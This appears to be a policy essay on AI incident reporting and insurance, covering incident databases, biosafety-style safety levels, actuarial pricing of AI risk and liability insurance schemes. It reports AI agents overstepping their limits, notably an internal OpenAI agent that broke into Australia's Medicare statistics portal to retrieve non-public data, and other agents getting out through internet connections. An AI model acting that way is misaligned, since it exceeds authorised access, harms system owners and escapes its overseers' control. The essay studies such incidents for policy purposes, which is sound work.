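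The 19 chosen cases don't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September. Parekh's *AI* (2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The total could be 19, more than 100 or tens of thousands, depending on the case definition. OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which could serve as a denominator, but dividing 19 chosen cases by billions of runs would give a meaninglessly small rate.

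### What happened with the Medicare portal

Australian records let readers follow one incident almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

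OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived, so the government also caused some of the delay.

If the incident had qualified, a 15-day limit like California's would have expired on 27 August at the latest. The limit would not have covered the first 54 days, because it runs only from when the developer notices the incident. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing, and the evidence was in the developer's logs. A reporting duty for agents therefore needs to include a duty to search those logs.

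OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Australian officials could examine their own server, but they depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done and why.

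| System | Case definition | Denominator | Independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and vaccine monitoring | Yes | Doses or prescriptions, often approximate | Regulators and health agencies |
| News-based AI databases | Yes, broad | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, narrow | Not required | State office reviews reports but need not investigate |
| EU AI Act | Yes, broader | Not required | AI Office has the powers; their use in these cases is unclear |
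| OpenAI's 19 reports | Written by OpenAI | Known to OpenAI, but the cases are a selection | No |
| Medicare breach | No AI-specific law applied | Not applicable to a single event | Government and parliament, partly reliant on OpenAI |

### A national database for AI incidents

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a two-track incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. It calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it, because insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are.

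NIST seems suited to NASA's role because it writes standards and does not punish companies, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. A developer might hesitate to tell that department about its own model's hacking. Congress could address this by forbidding NIST to share identifiable reports with other officials and limiting how regulators may use them. Insurers would also need usage figures to estimate how likely the next customer is to have a loss, because the database would show only how many losses had occurred.

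### How Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

Surveillance begins once something has gone wrong, whereas biosafety officers try to keep a dangerous organism inside the laboratory. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health have described four levels of containment since 1984. Anthropic loosely based the AI Safety Levels in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on them.

| Level | Typical organism | Laboratory safeguards | Anthropic's AI level in 2023 |
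|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless *E. coli* | Open bench, handwashing | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Trained staff, restricted access, cabinets for work that creates spray | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help to an attacker |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or limited autonomy |
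| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated zone | Not yet defined |

The useful idea borrowed from biosafety is that safeguards rise with the hazard. A laboratory does not need air-supplied suits for harmless bacteria, and a developer does not need heavy security for a chess program. The levels also changed what at least one company did. Anthropic had to think about the safeguards for the next level before it had a model that needed them. In May 2025 it applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

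Anthropic applied level 3 protections to Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model belonged at that level, though they had not established that it did. This was sensible, but it shows how much harder classification is for AI than for biology. A microbiologist can identify a known organism and look up decades of infections, whereas a developer has to infer a new model's hazard from tests, and a model may do poorly on those only because the testers prompted it badly. Biologists make classification errors too. In 2004, researchers in Beijing used SARS virus in an ordinary laboratory, apparently believing that they had inactivated it. Nine people caught SARS in the outbreak that followed, and one died.

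Outsiders also check laboratories' judgment. Institutions that receive federal money for recombinant DNA research need a biosafety committee of at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms. Anthropic consulted outside testers, but its own executives decided which safety level applied.

Laboratories contain Ebola by keeping it away from the public, but AI companies sell access to their models, so Anthropic's level 3 protections have to work while millions of people use the model. Biosafety is a closer match for training and testing inside a company, where the OpenAI agents got out through live internet connections.

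Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The policy still links stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, but it now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also drops the promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors do, and relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic's reasons included that tests made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that stopping while others continued would be a disadvantage. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

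## Can actuaries price AI risk?

An incident database would give insurers a count of past AI losses, but actuaries would still have to turn that count into a price. They can already price some AI risks. Since 2018 Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), has covered the risk that an AI tool makes more errors than its maker promised. Insurers also cover ordinary lawsuits over AI, mostly for small amounts and with a good deal of guesswork in the price. But nobody has found a convincing price for the failure of a model that thousands of policyholders use.

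### How an actuary sets a premium

To price a policy, an actuary starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size, or severity. Suppose an insurer covers firms against lawsuits over their customer service chatbots (the numbers here are invented). If two firms in 100 make a claim each year and the average claim costs $200,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 per firm. The insurer then adds loadings, which might be $1,500 for commission, staff and legal work, and another $1,500 for profit and the chance that its estimates are wrong. This brings the premium to $7,000.

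The insurer's own records may be too thin to show the true frequency. Actuaries deal with this by credibility weighting, which mixes the insurer's experience with that of a broader class of business:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × broader experience, where Z = √(n/1,082)

Here n is the number of claims. The usual standard gives full weight to 1,082 claims, because the observed number then has a 90% chance of being within 5% of its true average. With 30 claims, Z is only about 0.17. If those claims came from 1,000 policies in one year, the insurer's own frequency is 3%. If the broader class has a frequency of 2%, the weighted estimate is about 2.2%, and the expected loss rises from $4,000 to roughly $4,300.

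So the broader class gets 83% of the weight, and for AI the actuary has to choose that class by judgment. Claims against software firms and claims against professional advisers both resemble chatbot claims in some ways, but neither is a close match. The 1,082-claim standard also applies only to estimating the number of claims. If claim sizes vary so much that their standard deviation is three times their average, an actuary needs about ten times as many claims to estimate the total cost equally well, and the weight given to 30 claims falls to about 5%.

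### Why pooling fails when policyholders share a model

Selling more policies makes the average loss more predictable only if the losses are largely independent. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the average loss over 10,000 policies is about 22% of a single policy's, compared with 1% for independent losses.

A very rare event that hits every firm at once can give their losses a correlation of 0.05, which sounds small. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each has an overall 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. About once in 2,000 years, the model fails and every firm loses $1 million. All other losses are independent. The correlation between any two firms' losses is then about 0.05. In a normal year, about 95 firms claim a total of $95 million. In the year the model fails, all 10,000 claim a total of $10 billion.

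Claims records would almost certainly not reveal this danger, since the insurer could collect data for 20 years and see about 95 claims every year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so those calculations could also miss an event this rare. An insurer that wanted to survive it would need about $10 billion. If investors expected 5% a year for putting that money at risk, policyholders would have to pay $500 million a year on top of expected losses of $100 million.

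Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one event causes losses under many policies at once. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warned that the worst AI disasters might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and test the limits of what anyone can insure.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

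| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI | Rated a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Hard to judge unless someone has tested the system properly | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | Faulty code could disrupt many companies at once | Yes |
| Average loss | A moderate, predictable cost per claim | Large fines and reputational damage; little data | Yes |
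| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate a rate | Few records and very varied uses, though claims should become more common | No |
| Information asymmetry | Roughly the same knowledge as the customer | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can pay | Loadings for uncertainty may be too much for small firms | No |
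| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some outputs are harmful or biased | No |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

Later accounts of this verdict differ. CSIS says in one part of its paper that generative AI fails three criteria, is under strain on five and passes one. Elsewhere it says that AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it lists loss frequency among the failures instead of average loss. The original research team's summary, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), settles which three criteria AI fails: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

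Information asymmetry can shrink a market even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose half of all customers are careful with AI and have expected losses of $2,000 a year, while the other half are careless and have expected losses of $10,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $6,000 to break even. Many careful firms will decline, which pushes the break-even price towards $10,000. Economists call this adverse selection. The Geneva Association found signs of it in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, in which demand was highest among heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already suffered severe failures.

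Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. According to CSIS, a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collected little data on AI use before selling a policy, and that most answers rested on opinion. Insurers can correct some of this by asking better questions.

The rating for average loss depends on how one groups the claims. To show that AI losses have no stable average, CSIS lists Air Canada's payment of 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's wrong answer, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to a system generating false content, but criminals used a deepfake to deceive Arup's staff, and the Anthropic case concerned pirated books the company had copied. An actuary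 would put these losses in separate classes, just as motor insurers separate scratched doors from fatal crashes. Each class would still have few claims, but their sizes would probably vary much less.

The Geneva Association rates older kinds of AI, built for narrow tasks such as prediction or classification, as relatively insurable, though it calls its ratings subjective. Many systems that help make decisions about people are of this kind. The risk of discrimination is an exception, because one biased rule can affect every applicant and lead to a single very large lawsuit.

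### What insurers exclude

Many businesses may have AI cover that nobody has priced. Their general liability policies mostly predate the spread of generative AI and don't mention it, a situation insurers call silent cover. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed their existing policies covered generative AI. According to a July 2026 industry report cited by CSIS, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies of this kind.

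Insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts common policy wording, made standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and in April The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. W. R. Berkley's especially broad wording excludes claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it could let the insurer refuse a claim merely because the person suing mentioned AI.

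However, insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion. AIG obtained permission for one and said it had no current plans to use it. The 80% figure therefore measures what commissioners allow, not how many businesses have lost cover. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated. They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and that a separate market for cyber risks developed after insurers excluded them. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary lawsuits, but a few separate payments are poor evidence that insurers could pay 10,000 related claims at once.

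### What insurers sell

Other insurers, and agencies that sell policies backed by insurers' money, now offer cover that mentions AI explicitly.

| Seller | Product | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays when an AI system performs below a guaranteed level | 2018 |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from AI errors, false outputs and underperformance | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents, for customers certified against its own safety standard | July 2025 |
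| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | January 2026 |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within seven existing product lines | June 2026 |

Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, which CSIS describes as the top of this specialist market. Some products exclude the companies most likely to need them. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

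Frontier developers can buy more cover, though not nearly enough for the lawsuits they face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that. Developers also pass some of the risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A retailer that paid OpenAI $50,000 over those twelve months and then faced a $2 million lawsuit over the model's answers could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The retailer would have to pay the rest itself or claim it from its own insurer, which may have excluded AI.

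### A map of 55 threats

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which AI risks the insurance market covers. It compares 55 threats, such as false outputs, deepfake fraud and stolen data, with a total of 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations independently from public materials and settled disagreements by discussion.

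| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The study doesn't show that insurers cover about half of AI risk, as the last column might suggest. If an insurer's website listed false outputs as covered, the researchers counted this as explicit cover, even though the contract might not cover them, so they treat 243 as an upper limit. The percentages also weight a rare technical fault and a common fraud equally, and several of the 55 threats overlap.

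Leung and colleagues found several insurance products that cover false outputs and intellectual property claims, but none that covers the combined losses across many insurers' customers when a shared model fails. They also describe a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products cover model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, yet the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. One likely reason for this mismatch is that insurers can measure drift with a test. Another is that journalists rarely report a slow loss of accuracy, so drift may cause losses that don't appear in public records.

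Leung and colleagues rate false outputs as insurable on all six of their criteria, including independence between losses, which seems too generous. Their own examples of a shared failure include an update that makes a model give false answers to a certain kind of question. Mistakes in two companies' chatbots are independent when they come from each company's documents or instructions, but not when the same update causes both, and the insurer may not know which has happened until the claims arrive.

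### Can better methods replace missing data?

Actuaries price plenty of risks without long claims records. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that cyber insurance grew with the help of scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance before insurers had extensive claims histories, and expects insurance for AI agents to develop in a similar way. Catastrophe models, which insurers adopted widely after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, work in four steps:

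1. List thousands of possible events, with a probability for each.
2. Record which policyholders each event would reach.
3. Estimate how much damage each of them would suffer.
4. Apply the deductibles and limits in their policies to find what the insurer would pay.

For AI, the events might include a faulty update, a security hole or a government order that takes a model off the market. In a case similar to the last of these, Anthropic withdrew two models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of export controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using models of such events to study accumulation risk. For the rest of the premium, it proposes estimating expected losses from performance tests and data on how much customers use their AI, then adjusting them for safeguards and industry. It would then add a loading for accumulation.

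Actuaries can also use Bayesian methods, which start with an informed judgment and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose an actuary expects two claims a year per 100 policies and gives this judgment the same weight as 100 policy-years of data (a policy-year is one policy in force for one year). If the next 300 policy-years bring three claims, the new estimate is (2 + 3)/(100 + 300), or 1.25 claims a year per 100 policies, and the data already have three times the weight of the original judgment.

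Bayesian methods work much less well for rare catastrophes. One expert might expect a shared failure once in 50 years and another once in 10,000, with each giving their judgment the weight of that many years of evidence. After five years without a failure, their estimates would be one in 55 and one in 10,005. An insurer that took the first expert's advice would still charge about 180 times as much for the risk as one that took the second's. The actuary can state a price and explain it, but with so little evidence the price depends almost entirely on whose judgment the actuary chose.

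Catastrophe models have a similar weakness. Hurricane modellers have more than a century of storm records and a reasonable understanding of how wind damages roofs. But Leung and colleagues point out that AI model failures have no obvious scale of severity comparable to wind speed from which to estimate losses. An insurer can still use the second and fourth steps without probabilities. If 200 customers with $25 million limits all depend on one model, the insurer could owe them at most $5 billion. It can then cap its total cover for customers of that model, provided it has asked them which model they use.

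Risks may also change too quickly for insurers to learn from past claims. techUK (2026), a British industry body, reported after a panel discussion that even 15 to 20 years of cyber data had limited value for prediction because the threats kept changing. A Gallagher Re analysis cited by CSIS found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. An actuary who averaged claims over that period would badly misjudge the next year's claims.

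Some of the remedies therefore aim to get insurers fresher information. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch want insurers to monitor AI systems continuously, charge by the number of decisions or requests, and give discounts to customers who can show good testing and governance. Zhu would also vary the price with how much authority a system has to act. The same model is much less likely to cause a large loss when it drafts letters for a person to check than when it can send payments by itself. These are sensible ways to rank customers by risk, but insurers would still need claims data to work out how large each discount should be.

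Insurers may also have little commercial reason to do this work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that they usually prefer to enter a new market with small limits, spend little on modelling and learn from the losses that follow. Conservative early prices help to cover those losses. The $25 million and $50 million limits on AI cover fit this pattern quite well.

### Which AI risks have a usable price today?

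Actuaries can price narrow performance risk now, at least where a system has one task and the insurer can test it. The insurer can then generate as much test data as it likes without waiting for claims. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Suppose tests show that such a tool makes errors in 4% of cases, and its maker guarantees no more than 5%. Over 1,000 decisions, the measured error rate would exceed 5% by chance about one time in 20. Over 10,000 decisions, this would almost never happen, so nearly all the premium would cover the risk that the tool gets worse or that new applicants differ from those in the tests.

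This kind of guarantee suits systems that help make decisions about people, but it pays only the business that bought it. A family that the tool wrongly rejects for a mortgage gets nothing. The guarantee also depends on someone finding out later which decisions were wrong, and a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

Insurers can set a price for ordinary liability, such as lawsuits over false advice, copyright or discrimination, but they can't yet show that the price is right. They can borrow figures from professional and technology liability, keep the limits low and revise the premium every year. No insurer has published claims records for the new AI products in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the premiums match the losses. Prices should become more accurate as courts decide more cases, unless AI systems change faster than the cases arrive.

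Actuaries cannot reliably price catastrophes such as the failure of a widely used model or mass deaths from an attack that a frontier model made possible. No one knows the probability or the worst case within a useful range, and the losses would occur at the same time. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 and put public money behind private insurance. An insurer can still sell a frontier developer $50 million of cover, because the limit caps the insurer's loss, but the developer, the victims or the state would have to bear everything above that.

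## Do insurers make AI companies safer?

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can regulate some risks better than government can, because insurers collect detailed information about their customers and lose money when they misjudge a risk. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they wrote that officials, by contrast, "are not paid for performance".

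Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the idea that insurers can make the companies they cover safer. It has worked well for fires and fuel tanks, fairly well for nuclear reactors and rather badly for cybersecurity. For AI, much depends on whether insurers inspect the systems or only send questionnaires, and on whether legislatures require developers to buy catastrophe insurance.

### How insurers prevent accidents

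Insurers have several tools besides paying claims:

- They tie premiums to risk, so a driver who crashes pays more the next year.
- They attach conditions to cover, and can refuse a claim if the customer broke them.
- They leave part of each loss with the customer through a deductible.
- They inspect, as boiler insurers have done since the nineteenth century.
- They pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models.

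Fire insurance is the classic example of insurers improving safety. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, and Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, present it as a model for AI because it rewarded safer building. When electricity began causing fires, underwriters backed a testing laboratory, which opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark now appears on billions of products. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, stresses that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to underwriters, who lost money when it made mistakes. The insurers' national association also published a model building code in 1905, long before most cities had a good one.

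Cities gained better water supplies and professional fire brigades in the same period, so nobody can say how many fires the insurers prevented. The evidence from leaking fuel tanks is clearer. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after a US state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance, whose premiums reflected the risk of a leak.

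Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that wider car insurance led to more deaths on American roads. A liability insurer can save money without preventing harm, by helping its customers avoid or win lawsuits. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers who covered employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how not to get sued.

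### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. They think insurers have done little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks in more than two decades of selling cyber coverage.

Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. State laws required American companies to report thefts of personal data, but companies could keep most other incidents private, so the first policies mostly covered data breaches. Insurers later added other kinds of cover and built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their tactics. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. In response, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

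Insurers also seldom inspected their customers' security. They usually relied on a long questionnaire, which didn't show how a company had actually set up its safeguards. An insurer that investigated further risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter form. Because insurers knew so little about each customer's security, they set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium. Insurers also learned little from the attacks themselves, because the lawyers they supplied to manage an incident sometimes kept the findings off the record so that people suing the company couldn't obtain them.

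Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be as bad or worse for AI agents and chatbots. If an attacker uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and perhaps frequent enough to count. For agents and chatbots, they would prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, and they regret that the US did not impose such a duty for cyberattacks twenty years ago.

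Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the fullest case that insurance can make companies safer, and it gives a more favorable account of cyber insurance. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. The share jumped in 2020 and 2021, then returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected systems, but that can't explain the claims of 2019. And a return to profit shows only that insurers charged enough, since they can double their premiums and make money again while their customers suffer as many attacks as before.

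Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is better evidence that insurers can make companies safer. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) says that insurers helped make it standard because they were nervous about cyber risk. She gives no figures to separate their influence from that of software companies and regulators, but many insurers did make it a condition of cover.

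Insurers' security conditions were only as effective as their checks that clients met them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had stated it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that the company used it only to protect its firewall.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout's benchmark is the care a company would take if it bore the full cost of the harm it causes. Real companies usually take less, for reasons he calls distortions. Insurance adds moral hazard, which lowers care, while the insurer's efforts raise it. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if those efforts correct more of the original distortion than moral hazard adds. If a company already meets the benchmark, insurance can't improve its conduct and may make it worse.

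Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage to outsiders (the numbers are invented). A precaution that costs $60 million a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected damage from $200 million a year to $100 million. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Developer's insurance | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $60 million to the developer? |
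|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million, because it can lose only its $5 billion | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the precaution | $100 million | Yes |
| Full cover, with a premium set by revenue | Nothing | No |

The last row represents the cyber insurance that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. It's worse than no insurance, because an uninsured developer would at least pay for a precaution that cost $20 million. The example also shows why Trout wants a legal duty to insure, since no developer would voluntarily pay a $200 million premium to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

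The invented developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little. Trout expected this to be the main distortion in frontier AI, but to his surprise concluded that it wasn't. He thinks insurers could cover about $20 billion at most for one company, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each survive a judgment of that size. In 2025 he was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if the judgment didn't frighten their investors.

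Trout puts more weight on competition. Users notice when a chatbot gets its facts wrong, so developers compete to fix errors, but few customers pay extra for a lower chance that a model will attack someone else's computers. Safety research also helps competitors who did not pay for it, one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, and startup founders tend to be overconfident. He therefore expects the largest gains from insurance for catastrophes that harm third parties, and small or doubtful gains for everyday product faults.

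Insurers would still have to make the effort. They try hardest, he argues, when a few customers hold very large policies and when no competitor can copy their safety research. They do better still when the customers own the insurer, an arrangement known as a mutual. He contrasts two possible laws:

| | The law he expects to achieve little | The law he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
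| Harms covered | Many, including small accidents | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Permitted insurer | Almost any, including the developer's own subsidiary | A highly rated insurer, but not a subsidiary that insures only its parent |

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of this cover. He expects that no insurer would offer it above $500 million. He wants the government to encourage the developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers refuse.

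Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), though he says it did not fund the research. His conclusions only partly suit his employer, because he sees little reason to require insurance against the ordinary accidents its products cover.

His argument draws mostly on economic theory, and he doesn't try to measure either the distortions or the moral hazard. He concedes that insurers struggle with losses caused by criminals, who adapt, yet the law he recommends would cover biological attacks, which criminals would carry out. He also accepts that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but he argues that even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from deploying so much, so fast. That would help, but less than making each deployment safer.

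### The nuclear precedent

Electricity companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because they could not buy enough insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators carry insurance and limited what they would have to pay after an accident. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* sets out how the money was layered in about 2022 (the amounts have since risen):

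1. The operator of each site bought $450 million of cover for harm to the public from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 22 insurance companies. The average premium was about $1.3 million a year.
2. If an accident cost more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme would contribute up to $131 million per reactor. These are retrospective premiums, which nobody pays until an accident happens. Together they came to about $12.45 billion.
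3. Above roughly $12.9 billion, apart from a small surcharge, the operators' liability ended and Congress would decide what to do.

The premium for the first layer was about 0.3% of the limit. At the prices insurers mentioned to Trout, an AI developer would pay 20 to 35 times as much for each dollar of cover.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates badly. Its judgment seems to have been good. A 1981 study found that premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a leading government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, though, so some of that accuracy may have come from ordinary caution.

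The insurers' inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress had added retrospective premiums in 1975, but operators began to police one another only after the accident, once they saw that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual requires its customers to join the institute and uses the inspections in setting premiums. In one case, the institute got a company's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

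This is some evidence for mutuals, as Trout argues. But the mutual covers damage to the operators' own sites, while the insurance pool covers harm to the public. An operator has good reason to protect a reactor worth billions, whoever insures it. The record is therefore weaker evidence for mutuals that cover harm to the public, which is the liability Trout wants AI developers to insure.

### Could a few AI developers copy it?

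Five AI developers could match the nuclear industry's $12.45 billion second layer of coverage if each promised about $2.5 billion. They would also have a stronger reason to watch one another than nuclear operators do, because each developer would bear 20% of a pooled loss, while the owner of one of the 95 reactors bears about 1%.

But a small pool is fragile. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe about $3.1 billion each, possibly while frightened customers and investors were leaving the industry. The scheme would also leave out foreign developers that do no business in the country, and anyone who modified a published model.

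Monitoring would also be harder. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A law could exempt their safety work from competition rules, but it couldn't make them trust one another. The nuclear institute could also threaten to involve a regulator with the power to close a plant, but no American agency has a similar clear statutory power over frontier models.

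A shared reputation can encourage secrecy too. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other operators pressed them to settle. An AI mutual might encourage similar secrecy unless the law made it publish what its inspectors found.

Supporters of AI insurance disagree about whether to cap liability. Trout would accept a high enough cap, because he doubts that developers take more care once their potential liability passes a certain size. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. His objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear reactors, because reactors must also meet detailed safety rules that regulators know how to write.

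### Weil's proposals

Weil also wants compulsory insurance, but for a different reason. Several bills would have developers hire private organisations to certify them, and he fears that developers would choose lenient ones. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for the resulting harm. Insurers would review each policy every year, and again after a major change such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights.

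Cyber insurance is an awkward example for Weil, because cyber insurers had their own money at stake and competition still pushed them towards short questionnaires. He grants that bearing the risk is not enough to make insurers careful. He would also require them to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Any such scheme needs developers to be legally liable for harm. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, warned that insurance probably won't work on its own. If courts are unlikely to hold a developer responsible, its insurer can expect to pay out little, however dangerous the developer's models are. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must usually prove that the developer failed to take some recognised precaution. Weil would impose strict liability,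 making developers pay for harm even if they had taken every standard precaution, as the law already does for people who use dynamite. Trout also prefers strict liability, partly because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal defence and more from preventing accidents.

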